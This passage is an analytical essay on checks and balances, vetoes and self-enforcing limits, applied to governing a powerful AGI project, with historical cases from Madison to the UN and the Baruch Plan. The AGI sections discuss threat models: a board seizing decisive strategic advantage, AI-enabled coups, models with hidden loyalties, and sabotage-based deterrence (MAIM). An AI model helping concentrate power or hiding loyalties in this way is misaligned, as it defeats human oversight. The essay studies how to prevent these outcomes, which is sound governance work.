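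Madison assumed that politicians would defend the branch they served in. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disagreed in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), arguing that American politicians' careers and policies depend mainly on their party, so members of Congress have little reason to resist a president from their own party. The branches check each other much less when one party controls them all than when control is divided.

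The best-known American investigations of the executive branch took place under divided government. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the Watergate investigation, the 1975 inquiry into domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran–Contra hearings. In each case, Democrats in Congress were investigating a Republican administration. All four presidential impeachments between 1868 and 2021 also came from a House of Representatives controlled by the president's opponents.

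Suppose, for illustration, that each of three bodies would give way to an abusive enforcer one time in ten. If they decide independently, all three give way only one time in a thousand. But if a single party controls all three half the time, and they then all decide the same way, all three give way about one time in twenty.

Parties are not always so united. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt tried to add sympathetic judges to the Supreme Court. Although his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that splits within parties often prevent Congress from approving a president's agenda even when one party controls both. For the same reason, he expects divided majorities to struggle to restrain a president of the other party. Independent judgement within a party can therefore protect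 the division of powers, but it can also stop a branch from using its powers when it needs to.

Other presidential systems are no more reassuring. Juan Linz argued in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990) that a president and a legislature who win separate elections can both claim to speak for the people. Fixed terms often leave no lawful way to end a deadlock, which tempts the army to end it. Presidential democracies did collapse more than twice as often as parliamentary ones in the second half of the twentieth century. José Antonio Cheibub argued in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) that this was because countries with presidents were more likely to have emerged from military dictatorship, and democracies with that past are fragile under any constitution. His finding largely removes the reason to blame the separation of branches for these collapses, but it doesn't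 show that separation helps prevent them.

Elected leaders now do more damage to democracy than generals do. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions around the world. Using its data, Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg found in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the declines in democracy since the mid-1990s were gradual erosions by leaders who had come to power legally. In its 2025 report, V-Dem counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 but two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to rewrite the constitution. It then enlarged the constitutional court and chose the new judges. A division of powers can prevent this only if officials and citizens agree on when a leader has gone too far and are willing to defend the division.

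### Force needs one commander

Several people can share the power to make laws, but sharing the command of an army is much harder. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that disagreement is useful in a legislature, where haste does more harm than delay, but that an executive needs decision, secrecy and speed. In *The Federalist 74* he added that directing a war, more than any other task of government, calls for "a single hand". The Constitutional Convention had considered copying Rome's two consuls. According to Daniel Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* (1995), the memory of the battle of Cannae, in 216 BC, helped persuade the delegates against it. Ancient accounts say that the consuls commanded on alternate days and disagreed about whether to fight Hannibal, who destroyed their army.

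A guardian of deliberation might face the same difficulty. In the earlier probe example, each year the guardian's commanders spend arguing before they send the interceptor lets the probe travel almost ten light years further.

Hamilton also denied that a shared command would be safer. Each member of a ruling council can blame the others, so the public doesn't know whom to punish. A small group can also combine its members' influence while attracting less suspicion than one man would. He cited the decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates who kept power illegally, as more dangerous than any one of them would have been alone. Sharing command makes people safer only if the group is too large to conspire easily, and he thought a council of six to a dozen was too small. Madison similarly thought the members of Pennsylvania's large executive council were bolder about exceeding their authority because none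 of them bore individual blame.

### Arms spread among the states

The early United States combined one commander with divided force. Deudney calls the system a "negarchy", an order between anarchy and hierarchy in which the parts restrain one another. From 1787 to 1861 the union had a national government but, in his account, no monopoly on legitimate violence.

Robert Leider (2020), in *Federalism and the Military Power of the United States*, describes how military power was divided between the national government and the states. Congress had full authority over a professional army. Ordinary citizens served part-time in militias, which the national government could call out only to execute the laws, suppress insurrections or repel invasions. The president commanded the militias during that service, but the states trained them and appointed their officers. The country could therefore fight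 under one commander, but a president who turned on the states would have to rely on officers who did not owe him their positions. In *The Federalist 46*, Madison estimated that the national government could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, against nearly half a million in the militias.

Forces that can resist a tyrant can also refuse to do their job. Deudney notes that the Massachusetts militia would not suppress Shays's Rebellion, an uprising of debtors in 1786. During the War of 1812, several New England governors declined to put their militias under federal command. A guardian organised this way might need forces from the region most sympathetic to a launch in order to stop it.

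The system also protected state governments better than it protected the people they ruled, nearly four million of whom were enslaved in 1860. Lieberman (2025) surveys state violence in American history and argues that the national government's military capacity has often inflamed threats to democracy. His main exceptions are Reconstruction and the civil rights era, when federal force promoted democracy. In both periods, the federal government used force largely against white resistance in Southern states. That resistance would have been much harder to overcome if the states had been well armed and autonomous.

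In 1861 the arrangement failed altogether. Politicians had kept a rough peace between slave and free states partly by admitting new states in pairs. According to Deudney, the South's position began to seem irrecoverable when two free states joined in a row, Minnesota in 1858 and Oregon in 1859. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, eleven states seceded, and their militias gave them the beginnings of an army. At least 620,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. A balance between armed members is most dangerous when one expects to become permanently weaker, because it then has reason to fight or leave while it still can.

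The division of force between the states and the national government did not last after the union's victory either. Leider describes how Congress later created a national army reserve, required members of the state-based National Guard to enlist in it as well, and conscripted citizens directly into the national army. He considers these measures unconstitutional, although the Supreme Court has accepted conscription and treated the dual enlistment as valid. More importantly, he argues that a large national reserve made it easier for presidents to begin hostilities without asking Congress first. The states' loss of control over their forces therefore also weakened Congress's control over the president.

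Deudney thinks the early union may hold lessons for the European Union and for controlling nuclear weapons, though he grants that it was partly a product of its time and place. The states shared a language and much of their political culture, and an ocean separated them from the great powers. In *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, Marquis and Coyne reject the idea that the system could work internationally.

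### A coalition to govern the first AGI

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note from Forethought, MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar consider how a worldwide enforcer might arise without anyone planning it. They begin with a project that builds the first AGI and gets it to do what its developers intend. Someone has to decide whose instructions the system follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else reacted. They suggest that the board might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop rivals from building superintelligence and take control of resources in space. The board alone would decide whether to give power back.

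They call this scenario speculative and say it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated AI progress turns out to be. They think a private company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over first. They hold their recommendations weakly and address only this scenario. They would prefer a project run by several democratic governments under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Some years later, the members would negotiate a permanent one, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, but with AI to help them. Whether a body with that much power would let its term expire is a separate problem.

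The case for including several governments is Madison's argument that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. The case for leaving out most of the world is more controversial. MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that the United States would join a global democracy, and they cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member countries. They also argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Measuring representation this way makes excluding most people seem minor, but those people would have no vote on whether the coalition settled the stars. MacAskill and Hadshar would offer them large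 benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty, partly so that their governments do not steal the AI or attack the project.

Inside the coalition, each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes were allocated by population, a country could seize control by creating digital citizens or raising children in artificial wombs. If each country had one vote, a person in any of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times an American's voting power.

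A member's share of the votes can differ from its share of power. Suppose the largest member has 45 per cent of the votes, three others have 15 per cent each, a fifth has 10 per cent, and a simple majority decides. The largest member needs only one partner to win, and the other four can outvote it only if they all agree. The other four can vote in sixteen ways, and the largest member's vote decides the outcome in fourteen of them. Each smaller member's vote decides the outcome in only two of the sixteen ways the rest could vote. A higher threshold would protect the small members better but would let the largest block any decision by itself, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

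### Giving every branch the best AI

Even a well-designed board could fail if its members can't follow what the project is doing. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and may not carry over to a government with a vast AI workforce. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, gives a president 48 hours to report the start of hostilities to Congress and generally 60 days to get its approval, but machines might win a short war before the report arrives.

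Hadshar is interested in ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems. A legislature could then examine every contract and military order as quickly as the executive issued them, and a court could identify the illegal ones. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends building technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and allowing no single person to direct enough of it to stage a coup.

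Access to AI helps only if it is independent. The Virginia judges could not resist a legislature that paid them, and a legislature whose AI runs in the executive's data centres could lose access when it tries to object. If every branch uses the same model, a hidden loyalty or blind spot in it could weaken the checks between branches, as happens when a single party controls them all. Separate suppliers reduce this risk, though it may be hard to find several that are equally good.

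Hadshar also worries that strengthening one check can weaken another. Auditors who look for secret loyalties in AI systems might stop a company from staging a coup, but they might also remove a safeguard that a well-meaning company had hidden to disable its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback, because it gives officials more control over the technology they might abuse.

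Better AI also does not give a legislature or a court any force of its own. It can detect an illegal order more quickly, but someone or something must still refuse to carry it out.

### What would let members resist one another

At first, the members of an AGI coalition could resist with their own armed forces, and some could also withhold equipment that the others need to produce advanced chips. MacAskill and Hadshar mention that outsiders could use this equipment as leverage by threatening to withhold it unless the leading country shared its AI. If the coalition included the whole supply chain, that leverage would pass to the members who controlled each stage. The leverage might not last, because chips already in use would keep working and a superintelligence might find ways to replace the missing supplier.

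The members' relative strength could also change much faster than it did between North and South. Suppose two members begin with equal computing power, but one doubles it every six months and the other every nine. The first would have four times as much as the second after three years, and sixteen times as much after six. Fixed votes would not prevent this shift and would make it harder to see. The slower member would have the same motive as the South to break away early, and the faster one would have less and less reason to accept being outvoted.

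It is also uncertain whether the governments would want to resist one another. Governments usually guard their share of power, but a coalition of ten would be small enough, by Hamilton's standard, to conspire easily. Its leaders might gain more by dividing the world's resources among themselves than by defending each other's rights or those of outsiders.

The most dependable protection would be for each member to hold its own copy of the AI, with enough data centres and armed force to use it without the others' permission. No board could then disarm the members by a vote, and they could still appoint one commander for joint operations, as the American states did. But every member able to resist the enforcer might also be able to launch a probe. If each of ten members had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of making an irreversible move, or of letting a thief make one, the chance of at least one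 such move would be about 5 per cent a year and 40 per cent over a decade.

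## Giving every party a veto

A coalition member with its own AI and armed forces can resist the others, but it can also launch a probe by itself. A veto would let a member stop the coalition without giving it the means to act alone. The argument for requiring unanimity is that a power cannot rule anyone who can block it. If every party could halt the enforcer, the dilemma's fourth premise, that nothing is left to stop the enforcer, would be false. This assumes that the enforcer's soldiers or machines stand down when a party objects, and a written rule, like Madison's parchment barriers, cannot guarantee that they will.

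### The price of unanimity

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, asks which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side of later disputes he would be on. Under any rule, other people may make decisions that harm him, and reaching a decision takes time and effort. The expected harm falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because he can refuse anything that would hurt him. The time and effort rise, steeply near unanimity, because each person who holds out can demand something in return for agreeing. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort. For routine business that may be a simple majority or less, but for decisions that could ruin him it may be close to unanimity. Irreversible moves belong with the ruinous decisions.

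Holding out can be very profitable. Suppose a treaty would bring each of fifty parties a gain of 10. The last to sign can demand almost all of the 490 that the others stand to gain, so every party would like to be last.

Unanimity is hard to reach even if nobody bargains. If each party independently has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, it passes 59 per cent of the time with five parties and about 0.5 per cent of the time with fifty. If only forty of the fifty had to agree, it would pass 99 per cent of the time.

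The political scientist Douglas Rae raised a deeper objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). Requiring unanimity protects people from new decisions, but it can also harm them by preventing change. If closing a smoky factory requires everyone's consent, its owner can keep poisoning the neighbours. If abolishing slavery in the United States had required every state's consent, one slave state could have preserved it indefinitely. People who are badly off when a long reflection begins would have the same complaint if any of their rulers could veto reform. A veto meant to protect deliberation should therefore cover very little besides irreversible moves.

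### Launching, stopping a launch and ending the ban

Even within that narrow field, people use "veto" for three different powers.

| Veto over | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible move, such as launching a probe | Everyone's share in a decision that nobody can undo | Someone launches without asking |
| The use of force against whoever makes the move | Each party's safety from the enforcer | The offender, or a friend of the offender, blocks the response |
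| Ending the restraint | Those who want more time to deliberate | One party keeps the restraint in place for good |

Adding parties with a veto makes launches harder to authorize, but it can also make illegal launches harder to stop. With fifty parties, each with a 10 per cent chance of objecting, hardly any launch would get permission, which is what a guardian of deliberation wants. But if the guardian also needed unanimous permission to intercept an illegal launch, it would get that just as rarely, and the offender would be one of the fifty parties able to object.

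A veto over ending the restraint stops an impatient majority from settling the stars, but it is also how a pause with no agreed exit would become permanent, as Hanson fears.

Who gains from a veto depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed so that a veto in the United Nations Security Council could not stop sanctions from returning. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not block their return, although both refused to recognise the sanctions.

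A guardian could work the same way and intercept every probe unless all the parties agreed to let it go. A single party could then have a harmless spacecraft shot down. That might be tolerable for unmanned probes, but much less so if stopping a suspected offender meant bombing a city.

### One vote for sale in Poland

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the largest states in Europe, tried something close to a universal veto for more than a century. Its parliament, the Sejm, had long worked by consent. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński, probably acting for a Lithuanian magnate, refused to let a session run past its legal limit, and the other deputies accepted that his objection ended it. The practice became known as the liberum veto, and it allowed one deputy to break up a session and cancel everything it had passed.

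Nobles prized the veto as a safeguard against royal tyranny, and it worked to the extent that Poland's kings, unlike several of their neighbours, never became absolute. But about a third of the roughly 150 Sejms held between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto, and only one passed any in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. The Commonwealth could not agree on the taxes for a large army. From 1717 the law capped its forces at 24,000 men, while Prussia, though much smaller, would soon have about 80,000.

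Outside powers could exploit the veto cheaply. To defeat a bill under majority rule, they would have had to bribe about half of the deputies, but under the liberum veto they needed to bribe only the cheapest one. If each of 170 deputies had a 1 per cent chance of selling his vote, the chance that at least one would sell would be 82 per cent. Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve Poland's "liberties", and in 1768 Russia had the veto written into a set of permanent laws that it guaranteed.

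Poles could not use the veto when they most needed it, because a Sejm could suspend it by forming a confederation, which decided by majority. When Russia, Prussia and Austria seized nearly a third of the country in 1772, they had the next Sejm meet as a confederation so that no deputy could block the surrender of the land. Reformers used the same device to pass the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest of the country among themselves.

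The Polish case is a strong argument against a veto over the use of force, since a group planning a launch could stop the guardian from acting by bribing just one party. It is a much weaker argument against a veto over launches, because the group would have to buy every party's consent and meet the price of the most stubborn.

### The Security Council's five exceptions

The founders of the United Nations knew that universal vetoes had harmed its predecessor, the League of Nations. According to James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, the League's unanimity rule gave a veto to as many as 15 members in its Council and 58 in its Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. The UN Charter limited the veto to the five permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France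 and China. A substantive decision now needs nine of fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against.

James shows that the great powers argued less about having a veto than about whether a country could use it in its own case. American, British and Chinese officials wanted the parties to a dispute to abstain. The Soviet Union, which expected to have few friends on the Council, refused. Roosevelt also had doubts about abstention, because he worried that the United States would have no vote in a quarrel with Mexico. At Yalta in February 1945 the leaders compromised. A party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council was recommending a peaceful settlement, but it could vote, and so veto, when the Council was deciding on sanctions or force.

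Smaller countries attacked this arrangement at the San Francisco conference that spring. Australia's Herbert Evatt was willing to accept a veto "in a shooting-match", because the great powers would have to do the fighting, but not a veto over discussion. Stalin conceded that the veto would not cover discussion. The great powers held firm on the rest, and the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter to show the delegates that defeating the veto would destroy the charter. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

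*Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough and tentative study by Van der Merwe and Hadshar for Forethought, concludes that some such veto was almost inevitable, since Congress would not have agreed to join without one and the Soviet Union would have demanded one too. They add that governments expected the UN to command a serious military force, which presumably made a veto seem more important. The force was never created. If they are right, anyone proposing a strong enforcer should expect the most powerful states to insist on being able to block it.

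Because each permanent member of the UN Security Council has a veto, the Council cannot take enforcement action against any of them. In February 2022, eleven of its fifteen members voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed the resolution. The closest the Council came to an exception was in 1950, when it approved the defence of South Korea while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. UN forces went on to fight troops of the People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold China's seat.

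There is a serious argument for this kind of paralysis. Scholars whom James quotes point out that going to war against a major power makes little sense if the result is a world war. By stopping the Council from using force against a major power, a veto may have prevented a war worse than the aggression that went unpunished.

The UN Security Council veto is a limited answer to the guardian's dilemma because it protects only five countries from the enforcer. The other 188 members must obey the Council's binding decisions. Each permanent member can also block a Charter amendment that would remove its veto. The five exempt countries include those most capable of an irreversible move.

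### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it tried to close that gap for atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the authority was working. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

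Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. Governments would punish offenders under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Van der Merwe and Hadshar date the plan's defeat by Soviet veto to that day, but the Soviet Union cast its veto in June 1948, when nine of the Security Council's eleven members voted to approve the commission's proposals. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

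Both governments had a point about the veto. If a violator could block its own punishment, the treaty would rest on trust. But in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and most UN members sided with it, so punishment without a veto could have meant an American atomic attack approved by friendly governments. The Soviet Union therefore saw the proposed guardian as a would-be ruler.

The quarrel over punishment was probably not decisive, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb and had no wish to admit foreign inspectors. Dean Acheson, whose committee had drafted the proposal that Baruch revised, thought the punishment clause added nothing except a reason for Moscow to refuse, because punishing a great power meant war whatever the voting rule. His committee had relied instead on spreading the authority's plants among many countries. If one country seized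 the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own, and each could respond without anyone's permission.

### Sabotage as an informal veto

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think AI already gives rival states a power of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a deterrence regime called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

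The argument starts from what other states would fear if one state alone had superintelligence. That state might be able to disarm everyone else, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure its rivals. If it lost control of the system, they would be in danger too. They therefore have strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They could begin by covertly interfering with a model's training, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and as a last resort threaten other targets. Each step would give the state running the project a chance to back down.

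This amounts to a veto over one kind of irreversible move. It needs neither a vote nor an enforcer above the parties, and an offender cannot block it by objecting. But only states able to carry out the sabotage have this veto, so most of the world would depend on a few governments to use it well.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics and present MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can move to a more stable, inspection-based system. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that agreed warnings and escalation steps would make this less dangerous.

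### Can rivals see a bid for dominance and stop it?

A veto is useless to a party that doesn't know a decision is being made. In *Superintelligence Strategy*'s clearest example of a red line, a large number of AIs carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this leaves very little time to react. It is also hard to tell when a project has crossed the line, because AI takes over research work gradually. Nobody has bombed a data centre in response to this process, although Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it has arguably begun, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to AI engineering.

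Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will find it harder to track each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Inspections would help, but *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

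Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give such research months or years to reach superintelligence, which is enough time to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But a state knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research every month may never think that it has begun a bid for dominance.

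The next doubt is whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it. Abecassis notes that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those within its reach. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

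Delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is large. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. To deter it, rivals need more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, or more than 99 per cent if success would be worth 1,000. Several rivals are more likely to stop it than one. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance, two would stop it 84 per cent of the time and five 99 per cent. But having more rivals also makes mistaken attacks more likely. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, five would produce at least one such attack in 23 per cent of years.

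Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and on a fragile supply chain for chips. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to delay a state, but the state could still make an irreversible move later.

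### Would anyone dare to use it?

The threat of sabotage also has to be credible, and the most likely targets are nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China and the United States going to war with each other over what looks like harmless research, especially while many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. By the time a government had the evidence that would make it willing to attack, however, there might be too little time left for an attack to work, on Abecassis's account.

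If governments did take the threat seriously, they might become too ready to act on it. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories with growing paranoia. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM would make the first strike official policy.

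*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference in mathematical form. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / π

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike with a 10 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 9,100. With a 90 per cent chance, the prize need only be worth more than about 122. A secure arsenal keeps π low, so both sides can safely wait. In the model's AGI race, waiting is unsafe because the winner dominates the loser in every field, which leaves the loser no second strike. The loser also suffers the disaster if the winner loses control of its AI.

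Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it matters. MAIM works by stopping the project, not by retaliating afterwards, and they compare it to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison shows that states do attack dangerous projects, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. It is therefore important for MAIM that projects stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against drastic efforts to protect them.

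Developers have strong reasons to protect their projects against sabotage, since the same protection makes them harder for criminals to rob. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. This earlier red line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

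Others at RAND would give up the threat. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, conceal and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict progress.

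Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country control over the rest. If he is right, well-protected rivals could coexist without any of them ruling the others. But governments that can no longer disable each other's projects also can no longer veto what those projects do. For example, a country that can survive its rival's superintelligence may still be unable to stop that rival from sending a probe to another star.

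## Limits that rulers gain by keeping

A veto restrains an enforcer only if somebody is willing to act when the enforcer ignores it. Hobbes thought this would take a stronger enforcer, who would need a third to control him, and so on without end. A limit can avoid this regress by being self-enforcing, meaning that the people who would punish a ruler for breaking it do better by punishing him than by doing nothing. If a worldwide enforcer faced such a limit, the dilemma's fourth premise, that nothing is left to stop it, would be false even if nobody had power over the enforcer from above.

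Hurwicz describes a closed chain in which one guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Elections close a longer chain in the same way. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, the voters whom the police are supposed to protect can vote the supervisors out. Self-interest may be enough even without elections. Hurwicz gives the example of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their superiors, until higher judicial officials broke up the ring with a sting operation that also helped their careers.

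The circle of guards works only if their monitoring is effective, as Hurwicz says, and three guards could agree to split the treasure. He also warns against assuming too quickly that a limit enforces itself. Economists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only his own choice, and some infer that it needs no enforcement. Hurwicz replies that they have usually considered only legal moves. A minister who could gain nothing by any vote in parliament might still gain by arresting the opposition. A limit on an enforcer therefore has to survive every move the enforcer can make, including those its charter forbids.

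### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) modelled the policing of a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. The ruler can respect the rights of two groups, or transgress by taking wealth from one or both of them. Each group then decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to challenge him or acquiesce. He loses power only if both challenge him.

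The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui ran the game as a laboratory experiment. The payoffs below come from their 2012 paper, *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Each cell lists the payoffs for the ruler, A and B, in that order.

| Ruler's choice | Both acquiesce | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
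| Takes from A and pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

A victim loses 6. The ruler gets 3 of that, and the other 3 are wasted. A group that challenges the ruler loses 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds. The ruler can also take from B and give to A, which reverses the two groups' payoffs.

If the ruler takes from both groups, both gain by challenging him together, but each needs some confidence that the other will join in. A group that challenges gets 7 if the other joins in and 1 if it doesn't, compared with 2 for acquiescing. It therefore does better to challenge if it thinks the chance of the other joining in is more than one in six. There are two equilibria, one in which both groups challenge and one in which both acquiesce because each expects the other to.

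The ruler avoids this danger by taking from A and giving B a third of the proceeds. B now gets 9 by acquiescing, 8 by challenging alone and 7 by helping A to defeat him, so B does best to acquiesce whatever A does. A can foresee this and acquiesces too, because it would lose another 1 by challenging alone. The ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6, although the three together have 19 instead of 22.

If they play only once, the game has three equilibria. The ruler takes from A, from B, or from both, and in each case nobody resists. Respecting both groups is not an equilibrium, because he can always do better by dividing them.

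### Why B might defend A

B's calculation changes if the game continues year after year. Weingast showed that the groups can then protect each other by each challenging every transgression, including those against the other group, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever lets a transgression pass, both stop resisting for good, and the ruler takes from both.

When the ruler offers B a share of A's wealth, B can accept and get 9 this year but only 2 in every later year. If it helps A, it gets 7 this year and 8 a year afterwards. Refusing the bribe costs B 2 now and saves it 6 a year later. If B values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, it should refuse when

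6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which holds when δ is at least one-quarter. Most people value the future more than that, so B defends A's rights to protect its own. The ruler expects both groups to resist and respects the limit because 6 a year is better than nothing.

However, the repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler takes from A every year while B keeps its share. The model therefore shows that a self-enforcing limit can exist, but a society may never reach it.

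### Drawing a line that everyone can see

Real groups often disagree about whether a ruler has transgressed. For example, B may regard a tax on A as fair. If each group has an even chance of regarding a particular act as a breach and they judge independently, both will see a breach only a quarter of the time. A ruler who takes from A can then expect 8 × 0.75 = 6, the same as he gets by respecting the limit. If a published rule led the groups always to reach the same judgement, each would still see a breach half the time, but they would always see it together. The ruler could then expect only 8 × 0.5 = 4 from taking, so he would do better to respect the limit.

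A constitution can provide such a rule. It has no force of its own, as Madison said of his parchment barriers, but it can give the groups common knowledge of where the line is, so each can expect the other to resist when the ruler crosses it. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that widely known human rights laws similarly help administrators predict whether their colleagues will refuse an unlawful order.

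Some limits on rulers are much clearer than others. A rule that a president must leave office after two terms, for example, needs no interpretation. The legal scholar Mila Versteeg and her colleagues found in 2020 that about a third of the presidents who had reached the end of their terms since 2000 had tried to stay on, but none had ignored the constitution. Most tried to amend it, and many of the failed attempts met widespread public resistance. Even a clear limit therefore needs protection against changes that look lawful.

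Ordinary people can also carry out the punishment. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) object to equating law with a government that can enforce its rules. In their model, buyers can discipline a dishonest seller by refusing to trade with him. A boycott works only if enough buyers join, and each buyer has a private view of what counts as dishonest. A shared institution that publicly classifies conduct as rightful or wrongful can coordinate them without an army or police. It has to be impartial enough that people expect it to hear their own complaints too, or they have little reason to help punish wrongs done to others.

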